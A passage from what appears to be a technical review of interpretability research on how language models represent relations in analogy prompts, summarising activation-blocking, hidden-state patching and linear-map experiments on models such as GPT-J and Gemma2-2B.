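A language model can infer the relation from the example pair as it processes the prompt. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied this with questions such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only questions for which the model could state both facts when asked directly but couldn't find the answer without the example pair. Then they blocked the last token from using information from one earlier position at a time.

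Blocking *Jane Austen* or *1984* in the middle and upper layers lowered accuracy noticeably, while blocking *Persuasion* made little difference. By those layers, the state of *Jane Austen* already contained the relation "author of", because the model had processed *Persuasion* first. The researchers checked this by inserting the state into another prompt that made the model put the relation into words. They recovered the right relation much more often for questions the model had answered correctly.

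When an offset test gives a model only the name *Jane Austen*, nothing in the input leads the model to represent her as the author of *Persuasion* rather than as English or as a novelist. The test then has to recover the relation by subtracting two general-purpose vectors.

Work by Lee and colleagues suggests that a model can encode the relation in an analogy question but fail to transfer it to the new word. When they replaced the example pair in failed questions with one from a successful question, the output changed in at most 38.4% of cases. In up to 38.1% of the rest, they could correct the answer by copying hidden states between positions around the word "as".

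A model may even build the parallel structure while processing the prompt. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gave Gemma2-2B artificial entities and relations, and the model had to work out the correspondences from the prompt. The entities of the two categories were only weakly aligned at layer 7 but clearly aligned by layer 21. The diagrams showing this use principal component analysis, which, as Schluter warned, can make any two clusters look parallel. However, the alignment coincided with a fall in a separate measure of the distance between linked entities.

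The choice of layer matters for single words as well. Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map from athletes to their sports worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came straight after the name, the map kept working in the later layers. They attribute the failure to the last layers discarding information about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. This fits the low BATS scores that Mahajan and colleagues got from the final layers of LLaMA3 and Mistral.

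Conversely, a model's text can be wrong when its hidden state contains the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then had it complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J would have answered correctly without the false statements, but with them it gave the true answer in 2% of cases. The researchers' linear map, applied to the last mention of *England*, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases.
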